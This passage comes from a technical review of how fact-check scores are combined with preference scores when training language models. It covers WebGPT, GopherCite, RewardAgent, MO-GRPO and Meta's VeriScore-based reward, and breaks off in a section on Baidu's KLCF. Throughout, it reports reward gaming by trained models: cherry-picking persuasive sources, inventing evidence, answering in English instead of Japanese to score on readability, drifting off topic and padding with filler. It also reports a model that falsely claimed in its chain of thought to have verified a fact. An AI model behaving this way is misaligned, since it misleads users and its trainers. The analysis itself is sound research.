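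TruthfulQA is deliberately difficult, so it does not show how often supported answers are false on ordinary questions. The host of the AXRP podcast put that question to Geoffrey Irving, one of GopherCite's developers, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). Irving thought such cases were quite infrequent, but did not believe the team had computed a good estimate.

### Choosing sources that convince

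A model may pick real, relevant quotations because they are persuasive. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references" that raters would find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Such cherry-picking would be reward gaming, and exact quotation does not prevent it. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it.

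GopherCite's design left room for this. The preference model saw only the quotation, as the raters did, so it could not tell whether the next paragraph of the page withdrew the claim. The model also wrote its answer before its quotation:

P(answer, quotation | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quotation | answer, question, pages).

The host of AXRP objected that this trains a model to settle on an answer and then find the best-sounding evidence for it. Irving replied that the model reads the page before answering and that the team never intended a single quotation to be enough.

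There was little direct evidence of selective quotation at the time. OpenAI's announcement of WebGPT reported that there were already signs of it, and Nakano and colleagues pointed to WebGPT's tendency to accept assumptions built into questions. They tested this tendency by asking about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions in sceptical, neutral and affirming ways. Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the wording had no clear effect on whether the answers endorsed the belief. The test also did not compare models before and after preference training, so it could not show that the reward was responsible.

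The later experiment by Wen and colleagues provided better evidence. Its evaluators' feedback showed that the trained model both invented and cherry-picked evidence. An exact-quotation rule would have blocked the invented quotations but not the selective ones.

Both teams proposed debate as a remedy, with a second model looking for evidence against the answer. Debate could also help with true claims that no single passage can support. For example, to support the claim that no US president was an AI researcher, a model would have to quote the occupations of every president. In a debate, the claim would stand if the opponent could not find a counterexample.

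### The cost in rater time

WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes each and its demonstrations about fifteen. At those averages, the project needed roughly 3,600 hours for comparisons and 1,550 hours for demonstrations, for answers only a paragraph long. The specialists Xu and colleagues hired needed 15 to 30 minutes per question. Recruiting raters also took work, since only 24 of the first 100 people who tried out for GopherCite agreed with the researchers often enough to join the main pool.

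GopherCite's training run had 16,640 episodes, each with a response that needed a score, and best-of-64 selection needs 64 scores per question. The preference model computed these scores without using the source document.

WebGPT's raters marked the support for each claim by hand. Later designs automate this work, which makes it practical to check every draft during training. Judging whether the evidence is reliable is harder to automate. Menick and colleagues avoided the problem, much as FActScore later did, by telling raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

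## RewardAgent: adding a fact-check score to a learned preference score

WebGPT's preference model learned only from its raters' overall choices. RewardAgent, which Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University released in February 2025, computes a preference score and a fact-check score separately and adds them. Two earlier systems also separated factual errors from overall quality, and their developers had to decide how much weight to give each.

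### Fine-Grained RLHF (2023)

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual single preference score with three. Their model used supplied passages to answer each ambiguous factual question in a short paragraph. Annotators highlighted the faults in its answers and sorted them into irrelevant or repetitive text, incorrect or unverifiable facts, and missing information. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers.

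Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each kind of fault and combined them as

R = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness.

The factuality model was an early fact-check reward learned from human annotations. It read the supplied passages and gave each sentence +1 or −1, classifying 77.8% of sentences correctly. An ordinary preference model, trained as a baseline, correctly predicted which of two answers annotators preferred in only 57.2% of cases. Human evaluators found fewer factual errors in answers from the system trained on the three scores than in answers from the one trained on the preference model. They also rated the three-score system's answers better overall in 30.5% of comparisons and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest.

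Small changes to one weight had large effects. Here Wu and colleagues varied only the relevance weight:

| Relevance weight | Average length | Sentences the factuality model passed | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 86.0% | 0.241 |

With less pressure to stay relevant, the model drew more on the passages, which made its answers longer and more factual. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance score, the model copied large parts of the passages. When they removed the factuality score, the share of sentences passing the factuality model fell to 64.0%, below the 73.5% from before reinforcement learning. These figures come from the same reward models used in training, so they are not an independent measure of accuracy. However, a manual reading of 30 questions mostly matched the pattern in the table.

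### FLAME (2024)

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on two kinds of preference pair. The model first separated instructions that needed a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that did not, such as a request for a story about a pig going to the moon.

The model also acted as the stand-in judge, scoring from 1 to 5 how well each answer followed the instruction. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for direct preference optimisation. For factual instructions, the answers with the highest and lowest factual precision could form a second pair. Lin and colleagues discarded this pair if the judge's scores for the two answers differed by more than 0.5, which kept large differences in quality out of the factual comparisons.

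Lin and colleagues also changed the first stage of training, in which the model imitates example answers. For factual instructions, they replaced the human answers with the model's own because of a pilot study with a smaller model. Training that model to prefer answers written with retrieved documents over its own lowered its FActScore on biographies from 39.1 to 23.5, even though the retrieved answers were more accurate. They think this taught the model to state things it did not know. The models in this study answered from memory, so the problem may be smaller for an agent that can search.

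The next table shows each model's results on biographies and how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to general instructions over those of the model trained only on instruction-following pairs.

| Training pairs | FActScore | Errors per biography | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-following only | 42.3 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Factual only | 47.1 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Both | 44.9 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
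| Both, with the changed first stage | 47.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Before any preference training, the model scored 44.7 and made 26.8 errors per biography, so training on instruction-following alone made it less accurate. Training on factual pairs alone fixed this but made the answers less helpful. Training on both avoided most of the tradeoff. However, when Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method, its answers did not score higher than the base model's on any of their benchmarks.

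Lin and colleagues also tried choosing the factual pairs with a summed reward, the judge's score plus five times the factual precision. The multiplier gave the two parts similar ranges, since the judge's scores could differ by up to 4 points and the multiplied precision by up to 5. FActScore barely changed, from 44.9 to 45.1, and the win rate fell from 51.7% to 50.1%. In this test, adding the scores had no clear advantage over keeping them in separate pairs.

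### How RewardAgent scores two drafts

RewardAgent's reward for a draft y written in response to an instruction x is

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y).

Here r_RM is the preference score, each aᵢ is the score from an automatic check, and the sum covers only the checks that a router selects. The weights λ and wᵢ are all 1.0.

The router is a language model that reads the instruction and a short description of the two available checks. One of these tests explicit requirements such as a word limit: a model writes a small Python program for each requirement, runs it on the draft and averages the results. The other tests factual accuracy by comparing two drafts in four steps:

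1. A language model lists the most significant contradictions between the drafts.
2. It writes a search query for each contradiction.
3. It gathers evidence, either from Google or from its own memory.
4. It reads the evidence and both drafts, then gives each draft a score for accuracy.

Checking only the points where two drafts disagree takes much less work than checking every atomic claim. If two drafts make 40 claims each and contradict each other on one point, a method like FActScore needs 80 checks, while RewardAgent looks up only that point. Errors that appear in both drafts go unchecked. This doesn't affect the choice between the drafts, but training can reinforce those errors.

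Claims that appear in only one draft are harder to check. Under the prompt, the model lists contradictions between the drafts, or returns an empty list if there are none. A draft that wrongly credits the James Webb Space Telescope with the first image of an exoplanet does not contradict a draft that never mentions exoplanet images. The scoring model might still detect the error when it reads both drafts, but it would have no evidence about the claim.

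The preference score comes from ArmoRM, a model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) that predicts ratings on 19 scales, including helpfulness, correctness and truthfulness. Wang and colleagues rescaled the original ratings, which used different ranges, to between 0 and 1. They also subtracted a correction for verbosity, because most of the scales favoured longer answers. A small network weights the scales according to the prompt. Although Peng and colleagues describe the score as human preference, some of the training ratings came from GPT-4.

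### How the scale decides the winner

Suppose a polished draft makes the false claim about Webb, and a plainer draft correctly says that an older telescope took the first image of an exoplanet. The plainer draft gets the higher total if its lead in fact-check score, multiplied by that check's weight, exceeds the polished draft's lead in preference score, multiplied by λ. When every weight is 1, the draft with the larger lead gets the higher total, and the size of each lead depends on the scale of that score.

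ArmoRM's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, gives the model's score as a number between 0 and 1. The range of the fact-check score is less clear. Peng and colleagues describe it as an integer from 0 to 1, but their published prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and they do not explain how they converted between the two. The invented scores below show why the range matters.

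| Preference scale | Fact-check scale | Polished draft with the error | Plainer, correct draft | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | Plainer |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 0.9 + 7 = 7.9 | 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 | Plainer |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 10, divided by 10 | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | Polished |
| 0 to 10 | 0 or 1 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 6 + 1 = 7 | Polished |

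In the first two rows, any difference in fact-check scores is at least 1 point, and preference scores differ by at most 1 point. The preference score therefore only breaks ties, even though the weights are nominally equal. In the last two rows, a large enough difference in preference scores can outweigh a factual error.

Many other preference models give scores with no fixed range. Under InstructGPT's formula, about 73% of raters are predicted to prefer a draft that scores 1 point higher than another. If a fact check worth 0 or 1 were added to such a score, a draft that failed the check would still beat one that passed whenever more than about 73% of raters were predicted to prefer it. Replacing ArmoRM with such a model would therefore change how heavily the reward penalizes errors, even with every weight left at 1.0.

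The checks can also offset each other. A draft that contains a false claim but stays within the word limit can earn the same total as an accurate draft that runs over. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that, in general, averaging pass/fail checks gives equal rewards to responses that pass the same number of checks, even if they pass different ones.

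### Choosing the better of two answers

Peng and colleagues first tested RewardAgent without training anything. They gave it pairs of answers and measured how often it chose the better one, so random guessing would score about 50%. ArmoRM alone had an overall accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 72.5% for RewardAgent running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

The overall score averages results on three benchmarks. RM-Bench and JudgeBench contain pairs of answers that differ in factual correctness. Peng and colleagues built the third, IFBench, with 444 pairs to test whether answers meet requirements such as length and format, so about a third of the overall score has little to do with facts.

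The largest gain was on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate presentation. ArmoRM's accuracy there was only 34.6%, worse than chance, despite its truthfulness ratings and correction for verbosity. RewardAgent's accuracy was 60.2%. On the normal part, where style is less misleading, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.0%.

Some of this improvement could have come simply from consulting a second language model. Peng and colleagues tested this by replacing the checks with a single step in which GPT-4o mini scored the answer directly. The ArmoRM figures for RM-Bench and IFBench below are averages calculated from the published subsets.

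| Scoring method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM alone | 55.7% | 51.9% | 62.9% |
| Both checks replaced by direct scoring | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Only the fact check replaced | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Full RewardAgent | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |

Replacing the fact check with an overall score from the same model lowered performance by 19 points on RM-Bench and 15 on JudgeBench. Most of the factual gain therefore comes from finding a contradiction and looking into it.

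A version running on the weaker Llama 3 8B was less consistent. It scored higher than ArmoRM on RM-Bench but reached only 52.9% on JudgeBench, below the 55.5% it scored with both checks replaced. Much of the problem came from the router. When Peng and colleagues always ran the fact check on JudgeBench, accuracy rose to 73.1%. A developer training an agent only to write factual reports could avoid this problem by removing the router and fact-checking every draft.

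A stronger model can also do well without a separate check. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, scored 74.4% on JudgeBench, ahead of RewardAgent's 68.2%, but only 50.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench.

### Why a search engine did slightly worse

The 72.5% result came from a checker that used GPT-4o mini's memory as evidence. When the checker used Google Search instead, overall accuracy fell to 70.3%. Nearly all of the drop came from JudgeBench, where accuracy fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. On RM-Bench it fell by less than two points.

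Peng and colleagues suggest that search returned irrelevant or misleading material, but they did not analyse the failures. Their explanation fits JudgeBench, whose difficult knowledge questions often need reasoning that a few search results can't supply. A model may already know enough to answer such questions, and a loosely related page could lead it to change a correct verdict.

The difference is also small compared with other changes between the two runs. With search on, accuracy fell by 10.6 points on the easiest part of IFBench and rose by 11.3 on the middle part, even though the Python programs that check the requirements do not use search. With the Llama version, search lowered accuracy on RM-Bench but raised it on JudgeBench by 2.3 points.

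These results are a poor guide to how well the checker would work on research reports. Benchmark questions tend to cover established knowledge, while a report may discuss last month's court ruling or a company's internal documents, which the checker's memory doesn't contain. If the checker and the drafting agent learned the same misconception, the checker will confirm it. The checker also can't determine from memory whether a cited page supports a sentence.

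Training the checker to search may work better than only prompting it to use a search engine. *OpenReward* (2025) uses more than 27,000 synthetic pairs to train a reward model to gather evidence with tools before it judges long answers. It reports substantially better results than existing reward models.

### Selecting answers and training on them

Peng and colleagues then used RewardAgent for best-of-n selection. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o each wrote 32 answers to every question, and RewardAgent or ArmoRM picked one. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, and from two instruction-following tests. RewardAgent picked better answers than ArmoRM, even from those written by GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one running the checks. Always choosing the appropriate check improved the results further.

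They also trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with direct preference optimisation. For each instruction, the highest-scoring answer was the chosen one and the lowest-scoring was the rejected one. In one experiment, Zephyr wrote the answers, eight for each of 20,000 instructions. In the other, they came from UltraFeedback, an existing collection of answers by various models. The Llama version of RewardAgent ran the checks.

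| Source of answers | Scorer | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | – | 54.8 | 39.5 | 5.2 |
| Zephyr | ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr | RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 6.1 |
| UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 52.5 | 45.0 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardAgent | 55.1 | 44.1 | 5.8 |

MT-Bench is a conversation test scored by a language model, so it is a rough measure of quality. Training on ArmoRM's choices raised the MT-Bench score but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 2 to 3 points, the same kind of loss Lin and colleagues saw with instruction-following pairs. RewardAgent prevented this loss but raised TriviaQA accuracy by at most half a point over the starting model. The fact check seems to have preserved what the model already knew without adding much to it.

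The results were better when the training answers came from Zephyr itself. With UltraFeedback, RewardAgent scored slightly below ArmoRM on TruthfulQA and MT-Bench. Peng and colleagues did not measure citation quality or the factual precision of long documents, so their experiments do not show whether the reward would improve a research report.

### Weights and scales in online training

Best-of-n selection and Peng and colleagues' version of DPO use the summed reward only to pick the best and worst drafts. In online reinforcement learning, the size of each reward also affects how much a draft changes the agent.

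*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an online reward of this kind. The reward combines factuality rewards with a score from Skywork, another preference model, and penalties for bad formatting and excessive length. The preference score protects the quality of the text. A KL penalty would not be suitable for this because it would discourage the model from moving away from the base model it starts from, which writes poorly.

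Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out what happens when group relative policy optimisation uses a sum of rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and a draft's advantage is

corr(Rᵢ, A) = σᵢ / σ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the total. Suppose the preference scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the fact-check scores a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlation is 0.98 for preference and 0.20 for facts. Training would largely ignore the fact check although both weights are 1.

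In one experiment, they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, rewarding them with the sum of a readability score and a translation-accuracy score. The readability score varied more. One model, built on Llama, eventually gamed the reward by returning a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese. That sentence scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability. Across the test set, a GPT-4o mini judge preferred that model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

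The remedy was to standardise each reward within the group before adding:

A = Σ (Rᵢ − meanᵢ) / σᵢ.

With this change, the judge preferred the trained Llama model 68.8% of the time. *GDPO* (2026) also standardises rewards separately, and then standardises the combined result across the whole training batch. Its argument is that the plain sum hides differences between combinations of rewards. Take four drafts with pass/fail scores for quality and facts:

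| Draft | Quality | Facts | Plain sum | Sum after standardising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.42 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.73 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 |

The plain sum is the same for A, B and C. Standardising gives C more credit because it was the only draft to pass the fact check.

Standardising magnifies small differences when a score hardly varies. If three drafts have a factual precision of 0.90 and the fourth has 0.91, the fourth gets the same standardised score, +1.73, as it would if it were the only accurate draft in the group. The 0.01 difference could easily be a checker error. Equal influence may also be the wrong goal, since a hospital and a travel website would probably want to weigh accuracy against readability differently.

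### Use by laboratories and professional reviewers

Little is public about how AI companies combine fact checks with preference scores. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes using reasoning models as reward models for style, personality and helpfulness. It also mentions a separate effort during post-training to reduce factual errors in answers to information-seeking questions. xAI measured those errors as the percentage of atomic claims that contained a mistake. The paper does not explain whether that measure was part of the reward or how xAI balanced accuracy against style.

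The Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also use mixed rewards. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Kimi k1.5 combined automatically verifiable rewards, learned reward models and a weighted length reward. The Kimi K2 announcement lists mathematics and competitive programming as typical verifiable tasks, and writing a research report as a task usually viewed as non-verifiable. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), an outside summary, the model judges its own answers to subjective tasks against rubrics, and results from verifiable tasks help keep its judgments accurate. This differs from checking the facts in each report.

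Few published experiments use professional reviewers. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Oracle Health came close to a real professional setting by training Llama 3.1 8B to turn doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. GPT-4o split each note into claims and checked them against the conversation. The reward combined factual precision with recall, the share of the conversation's claims that the note included. It had no quality term and used no clinicians' ratings.

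On conversations from a dataset not used in training, precision rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and recall from 65.2% to 69.7%. GPT-5, acting as an outside judge, preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity but showed almost no preference on factuality, although it counted fewer unsupported statements in those notes. A clinician might also care whether the note puts the urgent finding first or omits a detail that would change the treatment, but neither the reward nor the claim counts give extra weight to either.

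Jhaveri and colleagues leave tuning with clinicians to future work. No published trial appears to have trained a drafting agent on both working professionals' ratings and an automatic fact check, so the weights that lawyers, doctors or editors would choose remain unknown.

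## Meta's factual reasoning reward: precision, detail and relevance together

RewardAgent looks up only the points on which two drafts disagree. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, went back to checking every claim in each new draft the model wrote during training. They released the work in August 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce factual errors in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. On six benchmarks of long factual answers, two such models made more errors than ordinary models from the same developers. DeepSeek-R1's factual precision averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B's averaged 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because reasoning models train mostly on mathematics and code, where facts about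 the world hardly matter.

The trained model answered from memory, and only the checker could search the web. Training could therefore teach the model to leave out details it was unsure of or to recall more of what it knew, but not to look anything up.

### The formula and the shortcuts it targets

The reward for a draft is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if the draft beats a reference answer, otherwise 0].

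T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from the draft, F is the number of those claims that it labels as supported, and λ and μ are weights that the developer chooses. VeriScore checks only the final answer, not the chain of thought.

The precision term, F/(T + 1), discourages unsupported claims. If ten of a draft's 40 claims are unsupported, the term falls from 0.98 to 0.73. The draft keeps most of its credit, whereas the binary reward in the next section gives no credit to a draft with any error.

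The detail term, λ · log(1 + F), rewards a higher number of supported claims, F, to stop a model from raising its precision by writing less. Because of the logarithm, each additional claim adds less than the last. With λ = 0.1, going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds about 0.065 to the reward, and going from 40 to 50 adds about 0.022.

The 1 in the denominator of the precision term prevents division by zero when a draft contains no claims. As Amatya and colleagues point out, it also rewards detail. A draft with one claim, if correct, scores 1/2, while a draft with fifty claims, all correct, scores 50/51, so the model is rewarded for writing more even when λ is 0.

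Neither term depends on the question, so a model that answered every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article would score well on both. The model did something similar in an early experiment. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A useful answer would have mentioned that Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation.

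The relevance term, which is either μ or zero, targets this shortcut. The stand-in judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model for training. It writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether the draft is better. It is prompted to choose the answer that follows the user's instructions better and is of higher quality, ignoring length and without verifying any facts. The judge therefore assesses qualities that VeriScore does not measure. The prompt also includes an instruction not to favour its own answer, although this may not remove the bias.

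### Checking a draft in under five seconds

This reward requires a fact check for every draft, and the existing tools were too slow for that. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, counted the steps in VeriScore. An average response has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore makes 14 calls to the model that extracts claims, 23 Google searches and 23 calls to the model that verifies claims. These steps take about 100 seconds when run one after another. Chen and colleagues give a figure of two minutes.

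Their training used about 4,000 questions, with four drafts for each. At two minutes per draft, checking all 16,000 drafts in sequence would take about 22 days. They cut the average to less than five seconds, which brings the total below one day. They kept every step, but extracted claims from all the sentences in one batch, ran the searches in parallel, and verified the claims in another batch.

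Fact-checking used nearly half of the 72 Nvidia H100s, which are high-end AI chips, even though the model being trained had only 8 billion parameters. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and verified claims on 32 of the chips. Another 32 updated the model, and the remaining 8 generated text. A full run also needs roughly 600,000 Google queries, assuming the model's typical 40 or so claims per draft.

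Rajendhran and colleagues tried to reduce the work of fact-checking by training an 8-billion-parameter model to read a whole response alongside search results for its sentences, then list and verify all the claims in a single pass. The average time fell from 104 seconds to 23. The model's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.94 when averaged for each of 12 models, but at only 0.80 for individual responses, which are what a training reward scores. Rajendhran and colleagues consider their checker too slow to be a good fit for feedback during training.

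### Results on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues had Llama 4 write 7,000 questions that people might ask, such as how saltwater intrusion barriers protect freshwater near the coast. In the first stage of training, the model they were training wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and learned to imitate whichever had the highest factual precision.

From there, they trained two versions. One used direct preference optimisation on 3,700 pairs, in which the chosen draft had clearly higher precision than the rejected one. The drafts in each pair had to be within about 10% of each other in length, because otherwise the model would learn to prefer short answers. The other used GRPO with the reward above, with μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, so the headline result comes from a reward without the detail term.

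The win rate in this table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After imitation and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

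GRPO raised precision by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23%. The untrained model's six published claim counts average 24.1, not 23.5, so the rise in supported claims may be nearer 20%. After training, about a third of the claims still lacked support, and more than half did on biographies.

DPO reached almost the same precision, but the judge preferred its answers much less often. Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision and length, without measuring relevance, so online training explains only part of that difference. When they ran GRPO with the precision term alone, its win rate was 43.5%. By this comparison, online training accounts for about 6 of the 17 points between the two methods' win rates, and the relevance term for the other 11.

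Asked about New York's Bellevue Hospital, the untrained model made up a founder, a figure for annual emergency visits and a job there as a psychiatrist for the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The trained model dropped these details and added a street address. In its chain of thought, it justified the address with the words "as I've verified it before", although it had no way to verify anything. Its answer also included safe filler, such as the statement that Bellevue, like many healthcare facilities, played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic.

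For the final scores, Chen and colleagues switched from the version of VeriScore used in training to the original, which has different extraction and verification models. Both versions define claims the same way and search Google for them, so both favour statements that are easy to confirm.

Other groups have had mixed results with the reward. *Only Say What You Know* used a reward with the same three terms as its baseline. With that reward, average VeriScore F1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for two smaller Qwen3 models. Amatya and colleagues used a tenth of the training in their rerun, which a later section covers, and did not reproduce the published gains.

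### Adding and removing the terms

Chen and colleagues trained further versions with different combinations of terms. All the figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
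| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward covered only precision, the model made more supported claims than before and less than half as many unsupported ones, rather than taking the expected shortcut of writing less. The judge still preferred the untrained model's answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the trained model including facts that had little to do with the question.

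Adding the detail term improved both factual measures but made the answers worse. Compared with precision alone, the model made 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95% of the additional claims were supported. A model that is wrong about a quarter of the time can reach that accuracy with general statements but not with specific facts, and Chen and colleagues found such general statements when they read the answers. Anyone who looked only at precision and claim counts would have picked this version as the best of the six.

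Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. Compared with rewarding precision alone, the win rate was 11 points higher, which is worth the small loss of 1.6 points of precision and one supported claim per answer.

With all three terms and λ = 0.01, the model made 3.8 more supported claims than the headline version and 2.0 more unsupported ones. About two-thirds of the extra claims were supported, which is close to the model's usual accuracy and suggests that fewer of them were filler. Chen and colleagues consider both versions reasonable, depending on how much extra information a developer wants. The win rate of 51.8% is hard to distinguish from 50%, since the sampling error on about 1,800 questions is two or three points either way.

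Raising λ to 0.1 gave the model 88% more supported claims than the untrained one, but off-topic material returned and the win rate dropped to 45.7%. This is unsurprising, because under the formula a draft can make up for losing the relevance bonus by multiplying its supported claims by about 2.7 when λ and μ are equal. It would need about 22,000 times as many if λ were a tenth of μ.

### How a small relevance term can work

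At first sight, 0.1 looks too small to prevent anything. Take the headline setting, λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, and compare a relevant draft that has 30 of 40 claims supported with an off-topic draft that makes 50 claims, all true:

- relevant draft: 30/41 + 0.1 ≈ 0.83
- off-topic draft: 50/51 + 0 ≈ 0.98

The off-topic draft scores higher, and μ would have to be above about 0.25 to change that. The gap is wider for a subject the model knows little about, since a relevant answer with 3 of 10 claims supported scores only 0.37. The model can therefore gain the most reward by changing the subject when the question is about someone like Leon Wildes.

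However, GRPO never compares these two drafts unless the model writes both in answer to the same question. It compares four drafts from the same model, and early in training these will usually have similar content and similar precision. The relevance bonus can then decide the order. In this invented group, every draft makes 40 claims:

| Draft | Supported claims | Beats the reference? | Advantage without relevance | Advantage with relevance |
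| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 31 | No | +0.024 | −0.026 |
| B | 30 | Yes | 0 | +0.050 |
| C | 29 | Yes | −0.024 | +0.026 |
| D | 30 | No | 0 | −0.050 |

The relevance term makes training favour B and C over A, which training would otherwise favour because it has one more supported claim than B. If A got its additional claim by padding the answer with a safe generality, the bonus discourages padding before it becomes common. A model can only drift off topic in small steps, and at each step the 0.1 bonus is large compared with the precision gained.

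The bonus has no effect when all four drafts get the same verdict. If they all beat the reference, the bonus doesn't penalize added filler until one of them loses. If they are all off topic, each gets a bonus of zero, so the bonus doesn't push the model back toward the topic. The term therefore works better for keeping a model on topic than for bringing it back.

The benchmark results partly fit this account. On Factory-Hard, training raised precision from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, the largest gains on any benchmark. The model had no search tool, so it must have recalled more facts from memory or made easier claims. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark where the win rate was below 50%, at 47.1%. But biographies started from a similarly low precision, 25.9%, and had a win rate of 59.8%.

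### Limits that Chen and colleagues acknowledge

Chen and colleagues say that measuring long answers accurately remains an open problem. They warn that a model optimised against VeriScore may learn what that particular metric rewards. They also did no human validation. At the $4 per response they quote, checking 100 answers from each of two models would have cost $800, and that sample would have been enough for a first test of whether the 23-point gain was real.

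They also did not try the reward on a model with a search tool, which they suggest as future work. A drafting agent that can search for relevant facts has less need to change the subject. It could still pad a report with true background from the pages it finds, and VeriScore would confirm every sentence.

### KLCF: a checklist of facts to include

Counting supported claims measures how much a draft contains, but not whether it contains the facts a reader needs. Chen and colleagues rejected VeriScore's recall formula because its target number of claims is "semi-arbitrary", and reported the plain count instead. In September 2025, researchers at Baidu released *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, whose method, KLCF, replaces the count with a checklist for each question.

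They build the checklists before training begins:

1. The base model answers each question eight times, with settings that make its answers vary.
2. A smaller model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier compares each claim with a copy of Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become the checklist.

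For a 14-billion-parameter model, this left about 11 items per question out of 38 true claims. During training, a verifier marks each item as consistent with the draft, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two scores follow:

checklist recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

These scores cover only the listed facts, so a separate truthfulness model estimates how likely each claim in the draft is to be true. It learned from the supported and refuted claims collected earlier, and its accuracy on a balanced test was about 83%. The best version of the reward gave checklist recall and checklist precision a weight of 1/4 each and truthfulness a weight of 1/2, and it also included the smaller terms for style, length and format described earlier.

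Suppose a draft matches seven of 11 checklist items, contradicts one and omits three, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.80. Its factual reward is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.80, or about 0.78. An off-topic draft that matches nothing and has a truthfulness score of 0.95 gets 0.48. Chen and colleagues' reward gave the opposite order in the similar example above. However, this protection against off-topic drafts depends on the checklist. If the base model could supply only the fact that Leon Wildes was an immigration attorney, the checklist would contain little else, and the essay on immigration law would pass.

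The Baidu team compared several rewards on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. One combined factual precision with the number of claims, much like the precision and detail terms above. These are the results on LongFact. Recall is the R of F1@K, with K = 64, and the win rate comes from GPT-4.1.

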